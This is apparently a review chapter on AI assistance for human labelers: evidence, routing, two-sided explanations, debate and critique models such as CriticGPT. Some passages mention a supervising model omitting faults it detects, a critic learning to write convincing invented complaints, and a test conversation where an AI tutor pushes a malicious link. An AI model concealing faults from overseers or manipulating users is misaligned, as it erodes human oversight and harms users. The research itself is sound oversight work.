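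The full output without its verdict was still less safe than evidence alone. When the assistant was wrong, labelers who saw its reasoning but no verdict did somewhat worse than those without help, as did labelers who saw only a verdict. The paper's estimates for these groups correspond to losses of roughly 4 to 8 points, though chance could explain them. A loss from seeing the reasoning would be unsurprising, because reasoning usually reveals the conclusion. A labeler who reads that "multiple sources confirm" a claim can infer that the verdict was "Accurate".

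The overall advantage of evidence is less certain than the table suggests. A gap as large as the one between 67.3% and 73.3% would arise by luck about 2% of the time, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and the chance that at least one of the nine would differ this much by luck is closer to one in five. Labelers with evidence also did not do significantly better than most groups given other kinds of help. When the team repeated part of the experiment with an accuracy bonus worth as much as the labelers' hourly pay, labelers with evidence scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, a difference that was not significant. The harm from wrong verdicts with reasoning is much better established. An effect that large would arise by luck less than 0.1% of the time, and the harm appeared again among labelers who could earn the bonus.

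Labelers who saw evidence coped well when the assistant reached the wrong verdict, but the experiment doesn't show how they coped when the evidence itself was bad. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the verdict was right, and a wrong verdict can come with sound evidence. Suppose a sentence says that Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1911. The assistant might quote an official list with prizes in 1903 and 1911, notice only the second date and wrongly conclude that the sentence is accurate. A labeler who saw only the quotation could spot the error. If the assistant had instead quoted a careless web page that mentioned only the 1911 prize, the same labeler might have been misled. The finding that evidence did no harm averages over both situations.

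If the effects in the table held elsewhere, labelers would do better with evidence alone when the assistant was right less than about 74% of the time, and better with reasoning and verdicts added when it was right more often. A team that tested both designs on all 1,918 sentences might therefore choose to show verdicts, then find that they made labelers do worse on the difficult sentences, where the team most needed human judgment.

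### Whether people use the evidence

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had earlier found a similar pattern with ChatGPT. People checked claims using ChatGPT's explanations, passages retrieved from reference sources, or no help. On claims where the explanation was wrong, people who read it were right 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who read passages and 49% for those without help. The people who read explanations spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with correct ones, so they do not seem to have noticed which explanations needed more checking.

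If evidence protects people, showing it next to a verdict might be enough. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested a design like this in *Show me the evidence*, with 208 online workers. Each worker saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, along with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents that opened with a click. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no reasons. For each claim, workers chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

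The reasons did not make people significantly more likely to accept a wrong verdict. Workers accepted wrong verdicts 39% of the time with reasons for the verdict, 32% with reasons for the uncertainty and 36% with no reasons. But workers who saw reasons read less of the evidence: 57% and 55% of the two groups opened both documents for every claim, compared with 83% of workers without reasons. Some workers said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanation, which suggests that reasons can sometimes expose a mistake as well as hide it.

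These results seem more reassuring than Jain and colleagues' finding that labelers did worse with wrong verdicts even when the evidence was on the same screen. But all of Warren and colleagues' workers saw a verdict and had access to the documents, so the experiment couldn't measure how much harm the verdicts did or how much the documents helped. Workers who doubted the AI could also ask for more research, whereas Jain and colleagues allowed their labelers to leave a sentence unjudged but asked them to avoid it.

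In the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. People who already have an answer may search for support and find it. This could be one reason evidence worked better in the DeepMind experiment when it came without a verdict, although labelers could still have looked for support for the sentence they were checking.

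### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues next combined labelers' judgments with the assistant's. They kept the assistant's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and let a majority of labelers decide the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the collection. This method doesn't need anyone to look at the cases where the assistant is confident, unlike the method of Berger and colleagues described earlier, which brings in a second person when the first disagrees with the AI.

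| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Labelers without help (majority vote) | 80.6% |
| Assistant | 87.7% |
| Assistant, with unaided labelers on uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| Assistant, with labelers who saw evidence on uncertain sentences | 91.3% |

The last figure follows from the results on the 280 sentences, where the majority vote of labelers with evidence was right 84.5% of the time and the assistant 60.5%. Gaining 24 points on 15% of the sentences raises overall accuracy by about 3.5 points, which removes nearly three in ten of the assistant's errors.

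Routing the sentences the AI is unsure about to labelers helps only if labelers judge those sentences more accurately than the AI does. They did here, because the AI's accuracy fell faster than theirs as its confidence dropped.

The 2-point gain from adding evidence may be partly due to practice. The ten-group experiment had not collected enough ratings per sentence for majority votes, so the team recruited 264 people for another round with evidence. People who had done the task before could take part, and the researchers acknowledge that this experience may partly explain the round's high accuracy. The unaided votes came from an earlier round. The team also chose the 62% cutoff because it worked well on these same sentences. A range of other cutoffs also beat the assistant alone, but testing on new sentences would give a fairer estimate of the gain.

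### How practice changed the results

In a later wave, the researchers returned to the same pool of workers, who by then had gained more fact-checking experience from these experiments and other teams' projects. Unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the whole collection, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 uncertain sentences, slightly above what labelers had earlier achieved on those sentences with evidence.

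Evidence no longer made a clear difference. The full output with confidence now lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, while the full output without the confidence score had no significant effect.

The 70.0% is almost the same as the 69.8% that less practiced labelers had scored with evidence, reasoning and verdicts, though only the later group also saw confidence scores. Still, the similarity suggests that the full output moved labelers toward the same level of accuracy whatever their skill. It left less practiced labelers slightly more accurate than they would have been without it, and experienced labelers less accurate.

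Routing the uncertain sentences to labelers was still more accurate than using the assistant alone. Overall accuracy was 90.3% when the labelers had no help, 90.5% when they saw evidence, and 88.9% when they saw the assistant's full output with its confidence. With routing in place, developers could have dropped the help and lost almost no accuracy.

Practice is the most likely reason for the change, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so the workers who came back may have been better or more motivated than those who left. If practice is the reason, evidence may have helped novices mainly by doing searches that experienced labelers had learned to do well themselves. In that case, a company that tests a justification on new labelers could keep using it long after it has stopped helping. The company would have to keep a group of labelers who work without the justification, and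 repeat the comparison as labelers improve, to detect the change.

### Suggesting two answers

Jain also directed a study that tried routing and assistance on a wider range of tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,886 questions came from nine sources and included factual questions, science problems, logic puzzles, questions about long stories, and conversations in which people had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI helper was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

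In one condition, labelers saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The researchers tested this on questions where the model was least confident and reported results for 122 of them. Individual labelers were right 28.4% of the time without this help and 38.3% with it. The model alone was right 37.7% of the time.

| | Without help | With two suggested answers | Gain |
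|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points (not significant) |

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance because people's accuracy clearly improved only where the model was right. It isn't over-reliance by Jain and colleagues' definition, because accuracy where the model was wrong rose slightly instead of falling below the unaided level. The pattern resembles the one Jain and colleagues considered ideal, in which labelers with evidence gained 8 points when the assistant was right and an insignificant 2.5 points when it was wrong. It is also unclear whether the two gains in the new study really differ. A rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the gap between them at 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the usual threshold for significance.

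Xu and colleagues also point out that when the model was wrong, labelers adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. Those who did were right in 22.0% of cases, compared with 28.9% for those who rejected the suggestions. (Adopting a suggestion could still lead to the right answer, presumably because the model's second choice was sometimes correct.) This is over-reliance in the looser sense of accepting wrong advice. But unaided labelers got about four in five of these questions wrong, so many who accepted a wrong suggestion would probably have made a mistake anyway. Those who rejected suggestions may also have known more or had easier questions.

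Other results give better evidence of harm. Without help, taking the majority of three labelers raised accuracy from 28.4% to 35.2%. With the two suggestions, it raised accuracy only from 38.3% to 38.5%, as one would expect if the suggestions led labelers to make the same mistakes. On 20 factual search questions, suggestions raised individual accuracy from 31.7% to 36.7% but lowered majority accuracy from 45% to 30%. The sample is small, but it shows why a gain for individual labelers may not carry over to the majority labels that developers train on.

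The researchers read through individual questions and found that suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check. For questions about long stories, people could use a suggested answer to work out what to look for, and individual accuracy rose from 35.4% to 54.2%. Suggestions did more harm on tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, where people seem to have accepted the suggestion instead of working through the steps. People also tended to favor the first answer shown, even when the second was correct.

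In another condition, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, passed those it was unsure about to labelers and combined all the replies into a final answer. This helped with questions that required several separate facts, but the method got every suspicious-behavior question wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. The model produced ten smaller questions about things like weeds and groundcover plants, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so labelers never had the chance to answer that question, even though nobody had given them a wrong verdict.

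Routing also gained far less than in the fact-checking study. It raised accuracy from 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. Labelers averaged 19 points below the model, and the model was wrong while the majority of labelers were right on only 8.9% of questions. Routing that identified all of those questions would have brought accuracy close to 78%, but the model's confidence poorly predicted which questions these were. On the suspicious-behavior questions, it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Labelers without help could also consult other AI tools if they didn't rely on them exclusively, so the unaided figures may include some AI influence.

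### From facts to preferences

The DeepMind team chose fact-checking partly because it is easier to score. In *Scalable Oversight*, a 2024 talk about the project, Sophie Bridgers said that factual truth is "arguably more objective than preference or quality judgments". The main comparison sorts cases by whether the AI was right, so researchers need to know the right answer, and many preference queries, like the one about necklaces, don't have one.

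Evidence also covers less of a preference query than of a factual one. In the Nobel Prize example, a quotation from the official list can show that response B has the wrong date, but not whether B's livelier writing makes up for the mistake. The DeepMind results therefore support showing labelers evidence for the factual part of such a comparison, particularly if they are inexperienced, and leaving the overall choice to them. The results don't show whether the evidence would improve that choice. Evidence might distort the choice if labelers gave too much weight to whatever the assistant could find quotations about and too little to qualities like tone and clarity.

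One possible substitute for a reference label is the choice people would make under better conditions. In a 2024 blog post, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues called humans "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human values. A commenter objected that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own answers on reflection. The researchers replied that they meant people are the source of information about their values, even if that information is hard to obtain, and suggested obtaining it through deliberation, incentives for careful thought and help from AI. The commenter doubted that this would settle the matter, because people's conclusions also depend on what they have read and how someone framed the arguments. This concern applies to AI-written justifications too, since they would be part of what people had read.

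## One-sided and two-sided explanations

Most of the justifications described so far argue for one answer, so labelers who read them have to think of the objections themselves. A two-sided explanation argues both for and against the answer. This could keep labelers from accepting a wrong answer that comes with a well-written justification, but it could also make them doubt a correct answer.

### Five ways to present an answer

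*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared one-sided and two-sided explanations on problems that people could hardly solve themselves. Online participants who had finished high school each saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and four of the eight answers were wrong by design. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

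The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working on a problem, and a third saw a summary of the trace, similar to what commercial chatbots display. The fourth group read a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, written afterwards by a second model. The fifth read reasons the answer might be right, then reasons it might be wrong.

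| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

("False trust" is the share of the answers participants accepted that were in fact wrong. The paper gives two slightly different sets of accuracy figures, and these are the ones that fit the acceptance rates.)

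Palod and colleagues call reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they lead people to accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Their own figures don't support "not informative". With one-sided explanations, acceptance rose by 13.6 points for right answers and 3.8 points for wrong ones. With the reasoning trace, it rose by 14.6 points for right answers and stayed the same for wrong ones. If the explanations had only persuaded, acceptance of right and wrong answers would have risen by similar amounts. All four groups with an explanation were more accurate than the group without one.

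The paper also states that, compared with no explanation, traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust and only two-sided explanations reduced it. In the table, however, false trust is highest with no explanation. The researchers attribute this high baseline to participants' limited knowledge. That is plausible, since someone guessing at random would score 50%, but it implies that the explanations gave people useful information.

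In statistical tests comparing each group with the two-sided group, two differences were significant. People with no explanation had 28% lower odds of judging an answer correctly (p = 0.032), and people with a one-sided explanation had 73% higher odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the twelve tests the researchers ran on accuracy and acceptance. In the paper's simpler comparisons of percentages, the margins of error for both differences include zero.

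No test compares one-sided explanations with no explanation, the comparison that would reveal over-reliance. Accepted wrong answers rose 3.8 points with one-sided explanations, which a rough calculation suggests is about half a standard error. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think one-sided explanations left people worse off than no explanation. It gives moderate evidence that two-sided explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers than one-sided ones did.

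The reasoning trace matched the two-sided explanation in accuracy, perhaps because traces also contain some objections. In the paper's example, the model stops partway through an integral to check whether a rule always holds.

As in the DeepMind experiments, the better format depends on how often the AI is right. Participants were 6.3 points less accurate with two-sided text than with one-sided text when the AI was right, and 11.1 points more accurate when it was wrong. These effects cancel out when the AI is right about 64% of the time (11.1 / (11.1 + 6.3)). The experiment used an AI that was right half the time, which favored two-sided text. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same acceptance rates would give 71% accuracy with one-sided explanations and 66% with two-sided ones, compared with 90% for accepting every answer unread.

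Participants were poor judges of which text helped them. They said that 83% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72% of the two-sided explanations and 57% of the traces. But a different model wrote the one-sided explanations after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so they could not show how R1 had worked. People who saw traces were also less accurate when they called the trace helpful (56%) than when they did not (67%). If a developer let labelers choose the format, they would probably choose one-sided explanations, which led people to accept the most wrong answers.

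### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied the one-sided explanations that chatbots give by default. In the experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional model whose responses the researchers had prepared using real chatbots. Theta's answer was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

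Explanations made people more likely to rely on Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. Developers would want a justification to have the effect that sources had, which resembles what Jain and colleagues found when they showed labelers quotations without a verdict.

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with consistent explanations, and also less than on wrong answers with no explanation. The researchers did not introduce the contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way.

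*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, the 2023 study described earlier in which people checked claims using ChatGPT's explanations, found that participants used the same clue. When they reached the right judgment despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason they gave (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then wrote that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant said the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

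Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. If so, labelers will have fewer chances to spot a wrong answer from its explanation alone and depend more on sources they can check.

### Arguing for both answers

In the same study's two-sided condition, ChatGPT wrote one paragraph on why a claim was true and another on why it was false, and participants saw them side by side with no overall verdict. The table divides the claims by whether ChatGPT's one-sided explanation reached the right answer.

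| What people saw | Accuracy where the one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |

Two-sided text removed the harm from wrong explanations, but also about half of the benefit of right ones. Both differences from one-sided text were significant, although each group had only 16 people. The two formats would lead to equal accuracy if the AI were right 60% of the time, which is close to the 64% calculated from Palod and colleagues' experiment. ChatGPT was right on 78% of these claims, and overall accuracy was higher with one-sided explanations (74%) than with two-sided ones (about 69%, as implied by the figures in the table).

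Participants' comments suggest why two-sided text worked as well as it did. In 42% of cases, they said they had chosen the more convincing side. In another 27%, they noticed that both explanations supported the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the side it was given. For example, one false claim was that the only verified original sled from the film *Citizen Kane* had sold for more than $100,000. Participants saw that both paragraphs mentioned more than one sled and concluded that the claim was false.

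Readers have this clue only when the model cannot, or will not, defend a falsehood, and ChatGPT sometimes did defend one. Another false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager, when he ranked fifth. The paragraph supporting the claim repeated that Torre was third and attributed this to Wikipedia, while the other paragraph gave his rank as fifth. A reader who saw only these two paragraphs could not tell which ranking was false.

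### Why debate might favor the truth

In that experiment, neither paragraph was a reply to the other. In a debate, two AI systems, often copies of the same model, argue for opposite answers and reply to each other over several turns. A judge then decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. During training, a debater would earn a reward for winning.

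The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one debater claims that Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1911. The opponent quotes the official list, which shows that she won one in 1903. The first debater must now concede or find a reason to dismiss the list, and any new falsehood gives the opponent another claim to refute. The judge only has to decide the point on which the debaters still disagree, without researching Curie's life. If the honest side usually wins, training debaters to win also trains them to be honest.

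Training models to debate an opponent may improve their arguments even when neither side can reply. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges read a single argument for each side. They were more accurate when the arguments came from models trained to win debates than when they came from models trained separately to persuade.

But the idea assumes that the judge can recognize a good refutation. A one-sentence falsehood may also take a page to disprove, and if the debate ends before that, the judge sees only two confident parties contradicting each other. Experiments with human judges can test whether the truth has enough of an advantage to overcome these problems.

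### When judges can read the source

The first large tests used arguments written by people, to find out whether the format was worth teaching to models. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid professional writers to argue for either the right or a wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Writers received a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. Each argument came with up to three excerpts from the story. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question and could also skim the story in that time.

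Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the excerpts. Adding the arguments did not help. Judges who said they had read the excerpts were significantly more accurate than those who had not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter of the judges said they distrusted the arguments, which is reasonable given that half of the arguments were for wrong answers.

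The researchers suspected that the arguments had failed because neither side responded to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they added a round in which writers attacked each other's arguments. They also selected the 16 best judges from a trial group of 32, gave them five minutes per judgment, and let them decline to answer. After the second round, judges who had read both sides' arguments and replies were right 72% of the time and wrong 21% of the time. Judges who had seen only the excerpts were right 75% of the time and wrong 17% of the time. The differences were not significant, and they nearly disappeared when the researchers penalized wrong answers more heavily.

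The honest side had an advantage in these debates. When the researchers graded a sample of the arguments, those for right answers scored higher than those for wrong ones. But every type of argument averaged above 7 out of 10, so the wrong side was still persuasive. Judges who already had the excerpts and could look at the story gained nothing from hearing the two sides interpret them.

### When debaters know more than the judge

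Debate has worked better where the judge could not see the source, according to earlier research reviewed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that when debaters had read a text hidden from the judge, debate led to more accurate judgments than *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models helped judges under similar conditions, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Human judges in that study reached 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025).

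In such experiments, debate gives the judge both facts from the hidden text and arguments about them. Parrish and colleagues separated the two by giving some judges the excerpts alone, and found that the benefit came from the excerpts. Experiments that compare debate only with a single adviser do not show how much of the benefit would remain if judges received only quotations from both sides.

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about Covid-19, a topic on which many people had firm opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who judged claims true or false before and after each session. One claim was that homemade cloth masks filter worse than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides, citing sources, and the judge could question either. In others, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a randomly chosen answer.

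Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views, it rose by 6.9 points with debate and fell by 7.5 with the adviser. Their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with the adviser, a gap that is described in the abstract as an improvement from debate. Among skeptics, the final gap was 4.7 points and not significant.

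The adviser's near-zero average effect hides two large ones. Combining the paper's figures for different kinds of session gives these results:

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Single adviser arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

At these rates, a single adviser would beat debate if it were right more than about 70% of the time. Choosing the adviser's position at random makes the comparison even-handed, but it also means the adviser is right only about half the time, and most AI systems that developers would use to help labelers are right more often than that.

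The same data support a weak form of the claim that lies are harder to defend. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched in 75% of sessions in which an unopposed adviser argued for the right one, while judges who began with the right answer switched in 51% of sessions in which the adviser argued for the wrong one. Judges gave up a correct answer much less often in debates. Among judges with mainstream views, this happened in 9% of debate sessions and 23% of adviser sessions.

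Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people and a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and they arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably also give the wrong answer to a question about American policy toward them in the 1970s. In the main debate condition, each person judged one question, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and then judged the question again.

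Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a significant gain. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and its final accuracy could be above 50% by chance. The adviser group also started 10 points higher, so the final gap between the groups was only 9 points, little more than one standard error by a rough calculation.

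Judges in these experiments had some sense of when they were right. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61% of judgments made after reading a debate were correct, compared with 75% when judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A developer who kept only these high-confidence labels would have to discard almost three-quarters of all the labels. Letting judges discuss the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy.

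Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. This would explain why Parrish and colleagues' results differ from the later ones, and research with AI judges is consistent with it. Carro and colleagues report that debate has not consistently beaten answering directly when judge and debaters have the same information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses debate to produce training labels rather than mainly to assist people, found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

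### The costs of hearing both sides

Two-sided text takes longer to read. In Parrish and colleagues' trial run, the better judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the first round of arguments and excerpts and another 56 seconds on the replies. Sessions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment averaged about 11 minutes, and debate produced a gain of 7 points. A company could use that time to collect several independent labels instead. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, the majority vote of five or six unaided labelers was 5.5 points more accurate than a single labeler. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but any test of debate for labeling should compare it with spending the same money on extra labelers.

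Another drawback is false balance. A model that must argue against an answer will do so even when nothing is wrong with it. In Palod and colleagues' example, DeepSeek R1 had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer was that someone might misapply a symmetry rule, or might get −1 at a step where the correct result is 1. Neither point identified an error in the solution, but a reader who could not do the calculation might have taken them as reasons to doubt it.

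ChatGPT did worse with the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Its case against the claim cited proposals for future missions as proof that several spacecraft had been there. It also treated the fact that Neptune has 14 moons as contradicting "more than 13".

False balance makes people rely too little on the AI, which is why accuracy fell from 87% to 73% where ChatGPT's one-sided explanation had been right. Accuracy may fall most among people who already know the answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who said they immediately knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time with no explanation and 62% with a two-sided one. Probably few participants knew the answers to such hard problems, so the difference may be due to chance.

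One way to limit these drawbacks is to show two-sided text only where the AI is unsure. The break-even points from the three experiments were between 60% and 70%, which suggests that two-sided text should help on items where the AI is right less often than that. The evidence is weak, however, because DeepMind's two opposed outputs had no clear effect on sentences where the assistant was right 60.5% of the time.

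All of these experiments used questions with a right answer. In a preference query, a two-sided explanation would probably argue for each response, and false balance would then distort how strong a preference the reward model learns. Suppose 90 of 100 labelers prefer response A, and 10 of them switch after reading an inventive case for B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two responses' scores shrinks from 2.20 (the natural logarithm of 90/10) to 1.39 (the logarithm of 80/20). A one-sided recommendation of the more popular response widens the gap, as in the necklace example.

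On an open query like the one about necklaces, both responses have merits, and a labeler with no verdict to copy may think harder about them. But if labelers choose the side with the better argument, as many of ChatGPT's readers did, their labels will partly reflect how well the model argued for each response. The reward model will then be trained on those labels as though they were preferences between the responses themselves.

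## Critiques written to help labelers find faults

An argument that an answer is good can be hard to check because it covers the whole answer. If a justification calls response B in the Nobel Prize example lively and accurate, a labeler would have to check every fact in B to confirm that it is accurate. If a critique points out B's wrong date, the labeler only has to check that date. The critique also leaves the overall choice to the labeler, as did the quotations that Jain and colleagues showed without a verdict.

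Almost any response has some fault, so a critique that lists many small ones can make a good response look bad. Labelers may also stop looking for other faults once they have dealt with those on the list.

### OpenAI's self-critiquing models

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI both to summarize one aspect of a text and to criticize such summaries. In one example, a user asks about the setting of a story about a quiet king, and the summary describes a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the story takes place in a video game. (The king is Steve, from Minecraft.)

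In the main experiment, labelers listed every fault they could find in a summary. Some worked without help, while others saw up to eight model-written critiques, which they could copy with a click and then edit. The model that wrote the critiques also wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the rest, and deliberately put a hard-to-spot flaw in some of them.

Labelers with critiques found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time. They edited only 15% of the critiques they copied. They found fault with 78% of the model's summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

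Labelers may have judged the summaries more harshly because they accepted bad critiques. The misleading summaries are a stricter test, since their writers knew what was wrong with them. Labelers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors by a rough calculation. The writers judged 71% of the faults listed with critiques valid, compared with 73% of those listed without. Labelers listed more faults when they had critiques, so the number of valid faults per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of invalid ones from roughly 0.23 to 0.39.

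Saunders and colleagues had first tried critiques on a task much closer to a preference query, in which labelers compared two answers. The team measured accuracy against the combined judgment of five unaided people. Critiques written by people significantly improved labelers' accuracy, but model-written critiques produced only small gains that could have been due to chance. The team dropped the experiment because detecting an effect would have taken too much labeling. This measure of accuracy may also have hidden some of the benefit, since a labeler who noticed a fault that the five had missed would have been counted as wrong.

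### Faults a model detects but does not state

A critique can't help labelers find a fault it leaves out. To find out how often this happens, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's estimate of how likely each answer was to contain a fault. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person rated how valid and serious each critique was, and the researchers chose the answer with the less serious critique.

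For summaries, the model's estimates picked out better answers than its critiques did. The model could apparently detect some bad summaries without giving a person a convincing reason to reject them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to fault, but the gap between detecting and explaining did not shrink. Among simpler tasks, the gap also appeared on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better than estimates on addition and on multiple-choice reading questions, where a program with the correct answers checked the critiques.

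Part of the gap may be harmless. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognize the style of a person who tends to write poor summaries, which would improve its estimates without revealing any particular fault. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a short account of the work, stresses a more worrying possibility, that a model meant to help supervise another could leave out problems it can detect. Developers could show labelers the model's estimate as a warning, but without a stated fault, labelers would have no way to check it.

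### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code from ChatGPT's training data. Its model, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that quoted passages from an answer and commented on each.

Training a critic on ordinary answers is difficult because labelers may not know which bugs an answer contains, so they can't easily tell whether a critique missed something or whether an obscure complaint is right. McAleese and colleagues therefore paid labelers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as though they had caught it in a review. In one example, a function was supposed to create several separate lists, but the altered version created one list and referred to it several times, so changing one would change them all. Labelers also tested each bug on an existing critic, which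 was supposed to miss it at least once in three attempts.

The labeler who had inserted the bug then compared four critiques of the code, three by models and one based on the labeler's own description. They rated each critique on whether it mentioned the bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained trivial complaints or nonexistent problems, and how good it was overall. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

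Like any model trained on its readers' approval, a critic trained this way could learn to write complaints that merely sound convincing. The inserted bugs limit this risk because the labeler knows at least one real fault that the critique should mention. They protect less against invented faults, which the labeler still has to recognize. McAleese and colleagues found that labelers agreed more about whether a critique had mentioned the inserted bug than about the critique's other qualities.

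The researchers also trained separate models to predict whether someone had tampered with the code. In the 10% of cases where the largest model was most confidently wrong, critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Critiques can therefore reveal faults that a model's yes-or-no prediction misses, which is the reverse of what Saunders and colleagues found for summaries.

### People, the critic and both together

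McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on code with inserted bugs and on code with naturally occurring errors that an earlier labeler had caught. They compared its critiques with those of people from the group that labeled ChatGPT's training data. The people had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Some of them instead started from CriticGPT's critique, which they could edit, cut or add to. Other labelers then rated the critiques without knowing their source.

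| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious bugs | Invented bugs | Preferred to people alone, on natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most | 62.8% |
| People with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |

On inserted bugs, which were harder for people to find, labelers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

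People working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they mainly helped by removing some of the invented bugs while keeping most of the real ones. Labelers did not clearly prefer these edited critiques to CriticGPT's unedited ones, since the two preference rates in the table are within each other's margins of error.

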